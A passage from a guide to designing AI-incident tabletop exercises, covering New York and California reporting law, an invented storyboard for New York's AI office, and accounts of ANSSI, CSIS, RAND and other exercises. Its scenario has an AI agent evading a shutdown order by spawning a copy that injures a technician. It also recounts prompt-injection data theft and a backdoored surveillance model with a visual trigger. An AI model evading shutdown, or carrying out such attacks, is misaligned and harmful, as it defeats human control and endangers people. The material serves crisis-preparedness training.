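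The published scenario is also inconsistent about the model's name and version numbers. People responding to an AI incident have good reason to treat a version number as evidence, because if version 2 learned from the poisoned data and version 1 did not, going back to version 1 might solve the problem. A careful group could spend most of its 17 minutes on a typing mistake, and might conclude that the attackers had swapped one model for another.

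A read-through should catch errors of this kind. Under the federal manual, the facilitator walks the other facilitators, the evaluators and the exercise director through the timeline before the session. It helps if someone who didn't write the storyboard reads every inject aloud, checking it against a list of names, versions and times. They should read the injects once in story order, then once for each participant, using only what that participant will receive. The participant readings often turn up a message that refers to an email nobody has sent.

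### Reporting deadlines in New York and California

A storyboard for a regulator needs real deadlines, because participants will look them up. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 work well together because the same incident can trigger a 72-hour deadline under the first and a 15-day deadline under the second. SB 53 is already in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the models requiring the most computing power.

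The incident has to qualify first. Both laws require reports of a *critical safety incident*. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines it as any of four things:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, materialises and causes harm;
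- a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under the first item, the theft of a model's weights requires a report only if somebody is hurt, so in an exercise built around a stolen model, the 72 hours might never start. Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury is a safer scenario because it also counts in California, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

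Suppose that a developer identifies such an incident at 09:00 New York time on Monday 1 March 2027. The limits are then as follows.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Who receives the report | Limit in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, ordinary report | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 09:00 on Thursday 4 March |
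| California, ordinary report | The developer discovers the incident | The Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March |
| Both states, imminent danger | The developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency | 24 hours after that discovery |

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives two starting points for the reporting deadline, joined by "or", and doesn't indicate which prevails if they differ. A developer could learn the crucial facts on a Saturday but not make its determination until a meeting on Monday. The regulator will want to count from Saturday, and the developer's lawyers from Monday.

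The California text, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, starts the reporting period when the developer discovers the incident. Summaries are less reliable. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly gives the limit as 15 days from the incident and calls the recipient the Office of Emergency Management. By that count, if a developer discovered an incident three weeks after it happened, the deadline would already have passed. Storyboard writers should therefore take their deadlines from the statute and note the time zone. A decision made at 09:00 in San Francisco would put New York's limit at noon on Thursday, New York time.

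New York's recipient is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which is part of the state's financial regulator, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). This may surprise participants who expect a cybersecurity agency. When lives are in danger, the developer may call a different body first.

### A constructed storyboard for New York's AI office

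Everything in this storyboard is invented apart from the laws and the public bodies. Its objective is for DIGIT's staff to decide, at each step, who must be told and what the office can demand, and to name the legal basis. The facilitator alone has the ground truth:

> A large developer based in California uses its own model as an agent to run the cooling at its data centre near Albany, New York. At 21:00 on Saturday 27 February, an engineer orders the agent to stop. The agent has started a second copy of itself, which the order doesn't reach, and the copy restarts a fan while a technician is working on it. The fan breaks her wrist. No outsider is involved. At 09:00 on Monday the developer's safety committee decides that this is a critical safety incident. On Tuesday morning it realises that three hospitals, two in New York and one in California, run the same agent to control their ventilation.

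| Scenario time | Recipient | Inject | Question | What observers should see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 15:00 | DIGIT | The developer's contact phones about a "safety event" near Albany and asks the office to tell nobody until the written report arrives | Whom does the office tell today? | A named person decides and gives a reason |
| Tuesday 2 March, 16:00 | Only the official who handles reports from the public | An employee of the developer forwards an engineer's message from 21:00 on Saturday: "It kept going after I stopped it, and she's hurt" | When did the 72 hours start? | The official shares the message, and the group picks a start time and cites the Act |
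| Wednesday 3 March, 11:00 | Only the state health department | A Buffalo hospital's ventilation ignored commands for ten minutes. The developer had warned the city's fire department on Tuesday and told no one else | Who warns other hospitals? | One agency takes the job and sets a time |
| Thursday 4 March, 08:30 | DIGIT | The developer's report arrives. It is 90 words long and includes no logs or list of customers | What else does the office want, and can it insist? | A written request with a deadline, and the power behind it |
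| Thursday 4 March, 14:00 | DIGIT and the attorney general's office | A reporter knows about the hospital and asks for a copy of the report | What can the office tell the public? | Two sentences ready to publish, and the name of the person who approves them |
| Tuesday 16 March, 10:00 | DIGIT | The developer reports to California. Its lawyer mentions that this report is 11 pages long | How could New York get to see it? | A choice of route, and a name to contact |

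The first inject is about disclosure between agencies. New York's office may pass incident reports to other government bodies at its discretion, and must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. The group can argue about whether a phone call counts as a report. On Monday, the players see no harm in keeping quiet. They find out about the hospitals only on Wednesday, and some will wish they had called the health department earlier.

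The employee's message makes the deadline urgent. If the 72 hours began on Saturday at 21:00, they end on Tuesday at 21:00, five hours after the message arrives. California's limit would also move, to Sunday 14 March. The group can phone the developer now, wait to see if the report arrives on time, or refer the matter to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation by a large developer. Giving the message to one official first tests whether that official passes it on, since New York has to accept reports from members of the public.

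The call from Buffalo raises the question of jurisdiction. A developer that discovers an imminent danger must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and a fire department could reasonably be one, so the developer may believe it has done its duty. DIGIT is legally responsible for AI incidents but may not have a list of hospitals, while the health department should have the list but may never have heard of the agent. If participants want the developer to warn the hospitals, they have to decide who will tell it to.

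The short report on Thursday is meant to frustrate the players. It may well be complete, because the reporting form covers only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report but does not have to. The players therefore have to look for a power to demand the logs, and finding none would be a useful result. The facilitator can then add that the developer's main contact is on a flight. Large developers have to register a second and a third contact with the office, and a well-prepared official will know where to find the list.

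On Thursday afternoon, a reporter's request forces the group to weigh confidentiality against safety. Incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law. The office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised information on incidents, but only from 2028, too late to help a hospital in March 2027. The group has to describe the danger clearly enough for a hospital engineer to recognise it, without releasing the incident report.

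The last inject depends on a difference between the two laws. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities". California may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which most naturally means California's own agencies. So New York could probably send its 90-word report to California, but California might not be free to send its 11-page report to New York. The players could ask the developer directly, go through a federal agency, or seek legal advice on the wording. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. A group from the Department of Financial Services might think of this without prompting. A version for several states should include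 Illinois, which has also legislated on frontier AI incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

In a three-hour session, the opening, a break and the closing discussion would take 30 minutes, leaving 150 for the six injects. The clock and hospital injects should get about 35 minutes each, the first phone call and the California report 15 each, and the other two 25 each, since giving all six 25 minutes would be wasteful.

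The facilitator needs one contingency inject here. If the official who receives the employee's message keeps it to themselves, the developer's lawyer phones after ten minutes to insist that the clock started on Monday, which should make somebody ask why the lawyer is raising the matter. Spare questions might include:

- What would change if the technician had died?
- Who would have answered the phone if the developer had called on Saturday night?
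- If someone had stolen the model and nobody had been hurt, would the office have heard about it?

### Faults to look for in a draft

The easiest fault to miss is a question with only one acceptable answer, because the writer finds that answer convincing. If the inject from Buffalo read "patients are in danger and only DIGIT can warn the hospitals", every group would send the warning and learn nothing about who should send it. The writer can check for this by showing the inject to two knowledgeable colleagues who aren't taking part, and should add a drawback to the answer if both give the same one within a minute. For example, a warning might lead dozens of hospitals to turn off ventilation systems that are working properly. A question with one right answer is fine when the aim is to teach a procedure, such as how to find the developer's second contact.

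Storyboards usually end up with too many injects because each agency on the planning committee wants one of its own. With 14 injects, the New York storyboard would leave less than 11 minutes for each, and every new message would interrupt discussion of the last one. To decide what to cut, the writer can remove an inject and see whether any later question changes. For example, the writer can cut a fall in the developer's share price on Wednesday if nobody needs to know about it on Thursday.

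Technical detail disrupts the discussion when officials can't use it. An engineer helping with the script might write that the agent "spawned a child process under a separate service account that did not inherit the termination signal". Officials will ignore this or ask the one engineer present to explain it, which turns the discussion into a lecture. If the script instead says that "the agent had started a second copy of itself, and the stop order reached only the first", they can ask whether hospitals could have second copies too. The fuller version belongs in the facilitator's notes, in case a technical participant asks.

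Some injects report news without giving the group anything to decide. "The incident is now trending on social media" will lead to ten minutes of general discussion about social media. The writer should ask what the group could do differently in the next hour because of the message. For example, an inject could report a false rumour that the agent has shut down a hospital's oxygen supply. The office can then deny it at once on the hospital's word, or wait two hours for an inspector to check while worried families drive to Buffalo.

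## Choosing the players and their roles

A storyboard specifies which role receives each inject, and organisers then have to decide who will play each role. They can ask participants to respond as they would in their own jobs, make them a committee of ministers or advisers, split them into rival teams, or give some of the roles to an AI model. Each arrangement gives practice at something different and makes the crisis unrealistic in a different way.

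| Arrangement | What it trains | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants as themselves | Knowing whom to call and what one's own organisation can do | People describe good practice and protect their employer |
| One committee of senior officials | Weighing choices for the whole government | Everyone is on the same side, and nobody speaks for the company |
| Rival teams | Anticipating how others will react | Players want to win, and guess at the motives of people unlike them |
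| AI models in some roles | Coping with an opponent that adapts quickly | The opponent may be more orderly than a real one |

### Participants as themselves

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ran an exercise of this kind on 11 February 2025, the second day of the AI Action Summit. It was held at Campus Cyber, a site near Paris that security companies share with public bodies. According to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), about 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, and some 70 companies were involved, from start-ups to technology giants. Another 50 people facilitated or observed. An annex lists 250 participants, presumably counting both groups.

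ANSSI held the exercise because it thought AI and cybersecurity experts didn't work together enough. It therefore divided both kinds of specialist evenly among the crisis rooms, which also included crisis managers and industry staff. Two facilitators ran each room, one an expert in crisis management and the other in AI security. This pairing is sensible because the first can keep the discussion moving while the second notices when a technical answer makes no sense.

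All the trouble in the scenario came through one fictional AI supplier, which suffered two separate attacks:

- The supplier offered an open-source model for office work, such as summarising emails and finding documents. Researchers published a vulnerability in it. Opportunistic criminals then used *prompt injection*, which means slipping instructions into text that a model reads, to take confidential data from several companies, including an invented financial firm.
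- A state-backed group had already broken into the supplier's network and poisoned the training data of another of its models. An invented airport used that model to analyse its surveillance video. When a particular symbol appeared on camera, the model began to misbehave, and a false alarm eventually led to the evacuation of the airport.

Participants discussed 11 guiding questions, many about "your organisation", so a bank's head of security who heard about the airport was meant to answer for the bank. In the ANSSI slides for facilitators, the storyline runs from 14:30 to 17:00. That leaves less than 14 minutes for each question, and most questions had several parts.

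ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* reports that participants wanted secure channels for suppliers to tell customers about vulnerabilities in AI systems, and written policies on when to disclose them. They also explained why the usual methods fall short. A software company can often send everyone the same patch, but an AI supplier's customers may have trained the model further on their own data, and a new version could undo that work. The supplier might instead strengthen the safeguards around the model, temporarily replace it, or send out small adjustments to its weights. It may also struggle to identify the word or phrase that triggers the flaw, and so be unable to tell customers what to look for.

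Their advice on a compromised system was more specific: staff should cut its internet connection but leave the power on. Disconnecting it contains the attack, but switching it off could destroy evidence, such as data held only in working memory. Staff also have to isolate more than one machine, because the model, its training data and its connections to other systems may all be affected. Meanwhile, investigators have to establish whether they are dealing with an attack or a malfunction, which participants thought was harder with AI than with ordinary software. An organiser could ask observers to check whether players follow this advice, for example by noting whether anybody orders the power off.

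Participants said the separation between AI and cybersecurity researchers was a major obstacle to finding and sharing new vulnerabilities. They wanted public alerts that data scientists could understand and act on, since data scientists build and maintain many of the systems at risk.

ANSSI's seating plan at Campus Cyber was a good way to get people talking about that divide, but nobody could see it in action because the data scientists and security officers shared a table. In a real incident, the data scientist who understands the model and the security officer who understands the attack may work in different buildings and never have met. An organiser who wants to know how much time the separation adds should put them in different rooms with a telephone.

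The findings are useful as expert opinion about what organisations should do, but they are weak evidence of what organisations would do. People who play themselves in front of customers and competitors have an incentive to describe good practice, and nobody in the room can check what they say. The summary is also inconsistent about existing crisis plans, first calling for a significant overhaul and later concluding that there is no need to rethink them completely. Perhaps different rooms reached different conclusions and an editor merged their notes. ANSSI's main report takes the milder view that existing crisis arrangements apply fully to AI but have to take account of its peculiarities.

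ANSSI published the exercise as a free kit in English so that other organisations could run it. The kit contains a briefing and a situation file for facilitators, the scenario, the guiding questions and a guide for players. It lists no role sheets, but people playing themselves don't need them. The facilitators' slides are marked "Do not distribute to the players", but anyone can download them, so organisers who reuse the kit should change the names and at least one important fact.

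Participants who play themselves find it harder to be candid when the host is also a customer. On 27 April 2026 the US Army held its second AI tabletop exercise at the Pentagon, with senior executives from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and other companies. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the Army wanted advice on where to invest in automated cyber defences. Several of the companies sell such defences, so they are well placed to explain what the technology can do but unlikely to recommend spending the money on something else. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit research group that was not there as a supplier, helped to design and moderate the half-day event, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*.

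### One committee of senior officials

In a committee exercise, everyone plays a member of the same government or an adviser to it. RAND's participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in which senior officials played cabinet members.

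This arrangement gives officials good practice at seeing a crisis from another department's point of view. A transport official who plays the finance minister has to ask what a shutdown would cost, and may remember the question after returning to the transport ministry. The arrangement also makes agreement too easy, because the players don't have the parties, budgets and old quarrels that real ministers have. If the committee wants something from an AI company, the facilitator usually has to answer on the company's behalf, and is likely to be more cooperative than the company's lawyers would be.

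The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, gave participants more varied loyalties in a simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025, which it describes in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Some participants represented American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others represented foreign actors such as China. They received ambiguous intelligence that an advanced AI company might have lost control of a system, followed by signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and then a report that China might have achieved artificial general intelligence. They had to judge whether the intelligence was true and what response would be proportionate, while working for institutions with different goals.

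One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events. His remark is better evidence that the scenario made him want a plan, a reasonable result for a training session, than that the US government lacks one. The exercise took place alongside a university symposium whose guests came from government, industry, academia and think tanks, and playing the CIA doesn't teach someone what is in the agency's plans, some of which are presumably secret. Organisers who want to find out whether a plan exists need to include the person who would have to use it.

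On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a war game for members and staff of two US House committees, one responsible for homeland security and the other for competition with China. The players took the roles of executive officials and their advisers. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes the scenario, in which China begins an enormous military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027. American officials can't tell whether it is a threat, a blockade or the start of an invasion. Intelligence analysts suspect that Chinese hackers are attacking the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need.

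The players had to choose which networks to defend first and how closely to work with the companies that run them. They also had to decide whether moving troops would deter China or make matters worse. The later attacks included a disinformation campaign and a prompt injection. Reporters had to leave before play began so the lawmakers could speak freely. That was probably good for the discussion, but outsiders have to rely on what the organisers and players chose to report.

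Lawmakers can learn a lot from playing an executive official for a day, especially if they later have to write the laws that such officials work under, but this doesn't give them practice for their own part in a crisis. Members of Congress won't decide which port gets the cyber defenders. They are more likely to receive a request for money or emergency powers, with a few hours to consider it. An organiser could rehearse that too, by having the players play their real roles after the final turn and consider a draft emergency law.

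The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) reports the lessons Michael McCaul, who led the members' participation, drew from the exercise. He thought Congress should look into including cyber weapons in military sales to allies, and he doubted whether the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of AI agents to simulate opponents. These ideas concern legislation and procurement and don't show whether anyone became better at handling a crisis.

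### Rival teams

*Intelligence Rising*, a game about a race to build very advanced AI, is designed to make players deal with other groups that are trying just as hard to get their own way, which a single committee never has to do. A typical game has two teams playing governments, such as the United States and China, and two playing technology companies. Most teams have two or three people.

Each turn has the same steps:

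1. Every team chooses up to two policy actions, in its own words. For example, a government might propose a treaty, and a company might lobby against one.
2. It also decides how to divide its AI research effort among different technologies on a chart, where some advances depend on earlier ones.
3. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep some choices secret.
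4. The facilitator works out all the results at once, using judgement, dice and scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

Limiting teams to two actions forces players to neglect something. Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some outcomes everybody loses.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Three facilitators listed what they had observed, then grouped their observations in a session led by a colleague who had not run any of the games.

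Cooperation was difficult, but good outcomes almost always depended on it. Teams often stole one another's model weights or research secrets, and the victims frequently found out only near the end. In about a third of the more recent games, China moved against Taiwan mainly because of competition for computer chips. Companies emphasised safety to governments but often neglected it in private. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the safety arguments well.

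This is worrying, but it is hard to know how much it reveals about real companies, because players face no real consequences if they gamble with humanity's survival and lose. The rules also shape the results. The facilitators report that government policy tended to be slow and reactive, but a government limited to two actions per turn will often be slow.

The facilitators observed that their players, who came mostly from Europe and the United States, were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. They add that a confident portrayal isn't necessarily accurate. Even American players were bad at switching from a president of one party to a president of the other when an election changed the government mid-game, so a team of Europeans has little chance of reproducing decisions made in Beijing.

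The facilitators still seem to have drawn some lessons about China from the game. Teams playing China tended to take safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States. The facilitators write that over the years they grew more accepting of the idea that China might win an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They may be right, but a game in which mostly Western players imagined how Chinese leaders would act is poor evidence.

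The paper reports several limits. The same three people helped to design the game, ran it, supplied the observations and wrote them up. They compared notes between games, so their impressions aren't independent. They filled in the record form after only 17 of the 43 games. Players tended to be young, well educated and affluent, and all the conference games took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI is common. The clients were mainly universities, student groups, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. The list of clients has no category for governments, though it puts three games under "other". The study therefore offers very little evidence about how serving officials play, let alone how they would act in a real crisis.

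Rival teams are still worth including in training. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players often came away humbler about planning after watching other teams ruin a careful strategy. This is the facilitators' impression, but it is plausible, and a committee exercise is unlikely to teach the same lesson. They also report that players who met in person were less distracted and more inventive than those who joined online.

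Rival teams take up people as well as time. If 12 officials need to learn how their own government works in a crisis, and six of them play companies or foreign states, only the other six practise their own government's roles. One small opposing team, or one person playing an uncooperative outsider, may be enough.

### Roles played by AI models

An AI model can play the opponent without taking an official away from the home team. CSIS trained an AI agent called Red Kraken on Chinese doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations, then used it to play Beijing in the lawmakers' war game.

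CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in which each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI or information, such as logistics software and disinformation. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. In the first of three moves, the lawmakers spread their defences, and their opponent, Red Kraken, concentrated on West Coast ports, which it disrupted for three to five days. It then added attacks on the commercial software and IT services that connect shippers with ports. By the third move, it was corrupting the data that companies use to forecast demand and schedule cargo.

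CSIS concludes that an adaptive agent made the game more realistic, because every defensive choice revealed priorities that the attacker could exploit. Some of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the attacker sees the defences before it moves. If the defenders put two tokens on each of the ten targets, the attacker needs five to win one, so it can win four. If they put ten on the ports and ten on the railways, the attacker needs only three for each of the other eight targets, so it can win six. The defenders can't keep their losses below four however they divide their tokens. The lawmakers may have learned something valuable about defending too many things at once, but they would have learned it from any competent opponent, whether or not it resembled China.

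CSIS goes further, writing that the game showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. Its account reports no test of that claim, such as ratings by China specialists. CSIS also has an interest in the claim being accepted, because it recommends that Congress fund more such games and work with think tanks like CSIS.

George Mason University's National Security Institute asked experts to judge an AI opponent. In November 2025, it brought together 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries for a simulated crisis in the Arctic. A Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. A version of ChatGPT played Russia. It had no special training, but the organisers gave it a long prompt with weights for different Russian institutions and a penalty for escalating too far. The NATO players had 30 minutes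 to agree on each response by majority, and if they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn.

The game was a research exercise on the AI player. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia gave its behaviour a mixed assessment. They thought the AI combined military, economic and diplomatic pressure in a consistent way and kept its actions ambiguous, as Russia often does. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned some oil exports and released staged video that presented Norway as the aggressor. The NATO players then split between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the argument in public.

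The experts' main complaint was that the AI playing Russia was too reasonable. It never made a direct nuclear threat or acted out of anger or humiliation. One specialist noted that the AI was logical and measured, while the Kremlin sometimes is not. Wolfe suggests this was because the prompt penalised escalation and because language models tend towards the calm, consensus view common in their training data. The AI also increased the pressure step by step whatever NATO did, and its orders always went smoothly, without the corruption or confusion of real Russian operations.

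The AI also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas that Russia doesn't sell to Poland. It declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" under a 1974 convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for one. Wolfe counts invented legal claims among the AI's strengths, because Russia makes doubtful claims and the players had to answer them, but also lists the misused convention as an error. The AI rarely explained why it chose one action over another, so nobody could tell whether it was bluffing or mistaken.

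People who know Russia found the AI plausible, but their ratings don't measure whether it predicted Russian behaviour, which Wolfe acknowledges is inherently difficult to check. No human team played Russia for comparison, and the experts might have had as many complaints about one. The organisers also used an old model. A current one would probably get the gas exports right, but someone would still have to specify how strongly pride influences the Kremlin, and specialists disagree about that.

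An AI opponent may already be good enough for training. It replies quickly and can play the same part for 30 groups in a row, which is also useful to researchers. But it needs supervision. In the Arctic game, a human gamemaster looked only for obvious errors, and some got through. In an exercise about an AI incident, someone should check each message against the ground truth and the list of who knows what, because a model playing the supplier might reveal a fact the supplier hasn't discovered yet. Organisers should be especially careful about letting a model play an AI system that has escaped control. The model may play an exciting villain, and officials may go home believing they have seen how such a system behaves.

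### Who is usually missing

Line regulators, the officials who supervise hospitals, power companies or airlines, rarely appear in public accounts of these exercises. The federal bodies at CISA's first exercise handled security, defence and law enforcement. The roles named in the loss-of-control simulation were a spy agency, a foreign ministry and a rival state. Yet if an AI incident harms people, it will usually do so through something a line regulator oversees. That regulator may have the only up-to-date list of affected sites, and is sometimes the only body with the legal power to close them.

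Exercises can leave out the relevant inspectors, partly because the organisers tend to be security agencies and think tanks, which invite people they know. Organisers can fix this by going through the storyboard and identifying, for each harm, which inspector would normally visit the place where it happens. For the airport in ANSSI's scenario, that would include the aviation safety authority.

Financial regulators are the clearest exception, because they run their own exercises. Besides the G7's plans, the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms withstand disruption. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate their responses to several cybersecurity incidents at once. The two exercises test different things, since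 a firm could pass the stress test while the authorities still disagreed about which of them should speak to it. The authorities can practise resolving that kind of disagreement only if they play themselves in the exercise.

AI developers often take part when they can play themselves, as they did at both of CISA's 2024 exercises. Organisers can more easily overlook them when assigning government roles. The loss-of-control simulation began with a possible accident at an AI company, but the institute doesn't list the company among the roles. In the lawmakers' game, players had to decide how closely to work with private port and railway operators, but the published accounts don't mention anyone playing an operator who could refuse.

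If nobody plays the AI company, officials who ask for its logs simply get them, without having to say which logs they need, by what time and under what law. A player in that role can ask these questions, and the officials may discover that they can't answer them.

The companies also hold their own rehearsals. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 9 October, reports that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI disaster. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected such an event within six to twelve months.

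According to Curi, the planners were mostly concerned with the political aftermath. They assumed Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI, and concentrated on educating members of Congress before that happened. Executives thought regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a catastrophe. OpenAI said its teams prepare by working through a range of possible scenarios, and that it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

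This suggests that a government exercise is missing something if an engineer is the only person who speaks for the developer. The morning after a disaster, the company's lobbyists may already be calling the legislators whom the regulator hopes to brief that afternoon. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed people, though, and it doesn't show that the companies neglect the technical side of a crisis.

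### Casting the New York exercise

The storyboard for DIGIT, New York's AI office, shows how an organiser might combine these arrangements. The office's staff should play themselves because the exercise is for them. Officials from the health department and the attorney general's office should also play themselves. If the person who normally takes reports is on holiday, their deputy should take part, because incidents also happen during holidays.

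The role of developer needs a player who isn't on the regulator's side. An employee of the company that the office expects to regulate most often would know the subject but might fear revealing too much. Someone from a different AI company, or a lawyer who used to work for one, also knows which excuses companies use and can speak more openly because the business they represent is invented.

A role sheet for that player can be short. It should cover what the character knows and wants, what they can decide alone, and how they behave when pressed:

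> You are the developer's lawyer. On Monday you know that a technician broke her wrist on Saturday after the agent restarted a fan. On Tuesday morning you learn that three hospitals run the same agent. You want to meet the legal deadline, say no more than the law requires and keep the hospitals' names out of the news. You can promise to call back within an hour, but only the chief executive can agree to hand over logs. You never lie. If someone asks directly whether other sites run the agent, you tell them what you know at that point.

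The last instruction matters most because it makes finding out about the hospitals depend on what officials ask. They wouldn't have to ask if the lawyer volunteered everything, and if the lawyer could lie, they might ask exactly the right question and still miss the hospitals because the player lied well.

The organisers could add a second player, the developer's head of government relations, who phones the governor's office on Thursday to argue that the regulator is exaggerating. This would put DIGIT under pressure from above just as it was drafting its public statement. Adding the player would also take at least ten minutes, so the organisers would have to cut something else.

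An AI model could play the reporter who calls on Thursday afternoon, since that part is mostly asking questions and requires little knowledge of the scenario. Having it play the engineer at the Buffalo hospital is riskier, because officials will base a decision about patients on what the engineer tells them. If the model invents a second ventilation failure, many of them will start responding to it. A facilitator with the ground truth in front of them should play the engineer.

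## Running a two-turn crisis session

RAND's Day After format is a good model for the session because it is short and needs little besides a room, a facilitator, an expert and a note-taker.

*"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes the first version, which RAND ran for the US Air Force to learn how Washington's defence specialists thought about the spread of nuclear weapons. Groups of 6 to 12 people acted as advisers to the president. They began on the day of a sudden change, such as a hostile country brandishing a new nuclear weapon, then moved to the day after somebody had used one. Finally, they went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and asked which policies might have prevented the crisis. Each step ended with a memo to the president.

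The researchers considered having a second group play the new nuclear power. They decided against it because each game might have gone differently, making the groups hard to compare, and because running the game would have distracted the staff from watching the players.

In 1995 RAND adapted the format to cyberattacks, using a crisis between Iran and the United States over Saudi Arabia. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a half-day session for eight to ten people, led by a chairman. The AI version takes two hours. Shamir and colleagues have since used the format with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

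### The two hours

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the AI version. Each session has 10 to 16 participants, who don't need to prepare. RAND kept the demands low so it could repeat the exercise many times with different kinds of people.

Players who sit as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that works out advice for the president, role-play only lightly. Whoever plays the treasury secretary should worry about the banks, but needn't guess what the real secretary would say. This suits people who have had no time to study a part, but it also means much of what they say is their own opinion.

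RAND fixes the total length and the number of turns. Organisers who want to copy the format could divide the time like this:

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The facilitator hands out the offices and explains the rules |
| 10–20 | An expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions |
| 20–55 | Turn 1: the group discusses its aims and options, then makes a recommendation |
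| 55–65 | The expert returns with new facts |
| 65–95 | Turn 2: the group discusses the changed crisis and makes a new recommendation |
| 95–105 | The group looks back at its first recommendation |
| 105–120 | The group asks what earlier action would have helped |

On this timetable, 12 players share 65 minutes of discussion across the two turns, or a little over five minutes each. That leaves no time for a long briefing, and a player who talks for ten minutes takes about five minutes from the others.

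The crisis usually gets worse in the second turn, though sometimes it just takes an unexpected direction. The second turn is scripted in advance, so every group faces much the same new facts whatever it decided in the first. This keeps the runs comparable, but a group that chooses badly never sees its choice fail. Looking back at the first turn partly makes up for this. A facilitator might ask, "Knowing what you know now, which of your first orders would you cancel?"

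### What the facilitator and the notetaker do

The facilitator plays the national security adviser, who has to take a recommendation to the president, and this gives them a good excuse to interrupt. If a former deputy secretary is giving a vague speech, saying "The president will ask me what this costs" works better than telling them to be more specific.

RAND defines the facilitator's job as drawing out responses and discussion. In practice, this means asking questions that don't suggest an answer. For example, "What would you need to know before you called Beijing?" is better than "Shouldn't we be talking to Beijing?", and the answers give the notetaker something useful to write down.

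A dedicated notetaker listens for the issues on which the discussion depends, the capabilities players wish they had, and the playbooks they want written. RAND asks notetakers to record what players imply as well as what they say. For example, if a player asks, "Can we turn off every delivery robot in California tonight?", a notetaker might write that the government needs the power to shut down robots. That is an interpretation, since the player may only have wanted to know the answer. Separate columns for players' words and the notetaker's interpretations help keep the two distinct.

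RAND analysts who watched the sessions then review the notes from all the runs for recurring issues, capabilities and playbooks. Their after-action reports cover what players wanted well but give much less detail on what each group finally recommended. The notes also may not show whether anyone learned anything.

### Robot Insurgency: who did this?

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Turn 1 begins just after a huge cyberattack on software-controlled machines, including autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the equipment that runs water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the United States, and an intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. The players don't know who is responsible.

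All four groups debated the question, and the players' advice depended on the answer:

- If China did it, players considered it an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
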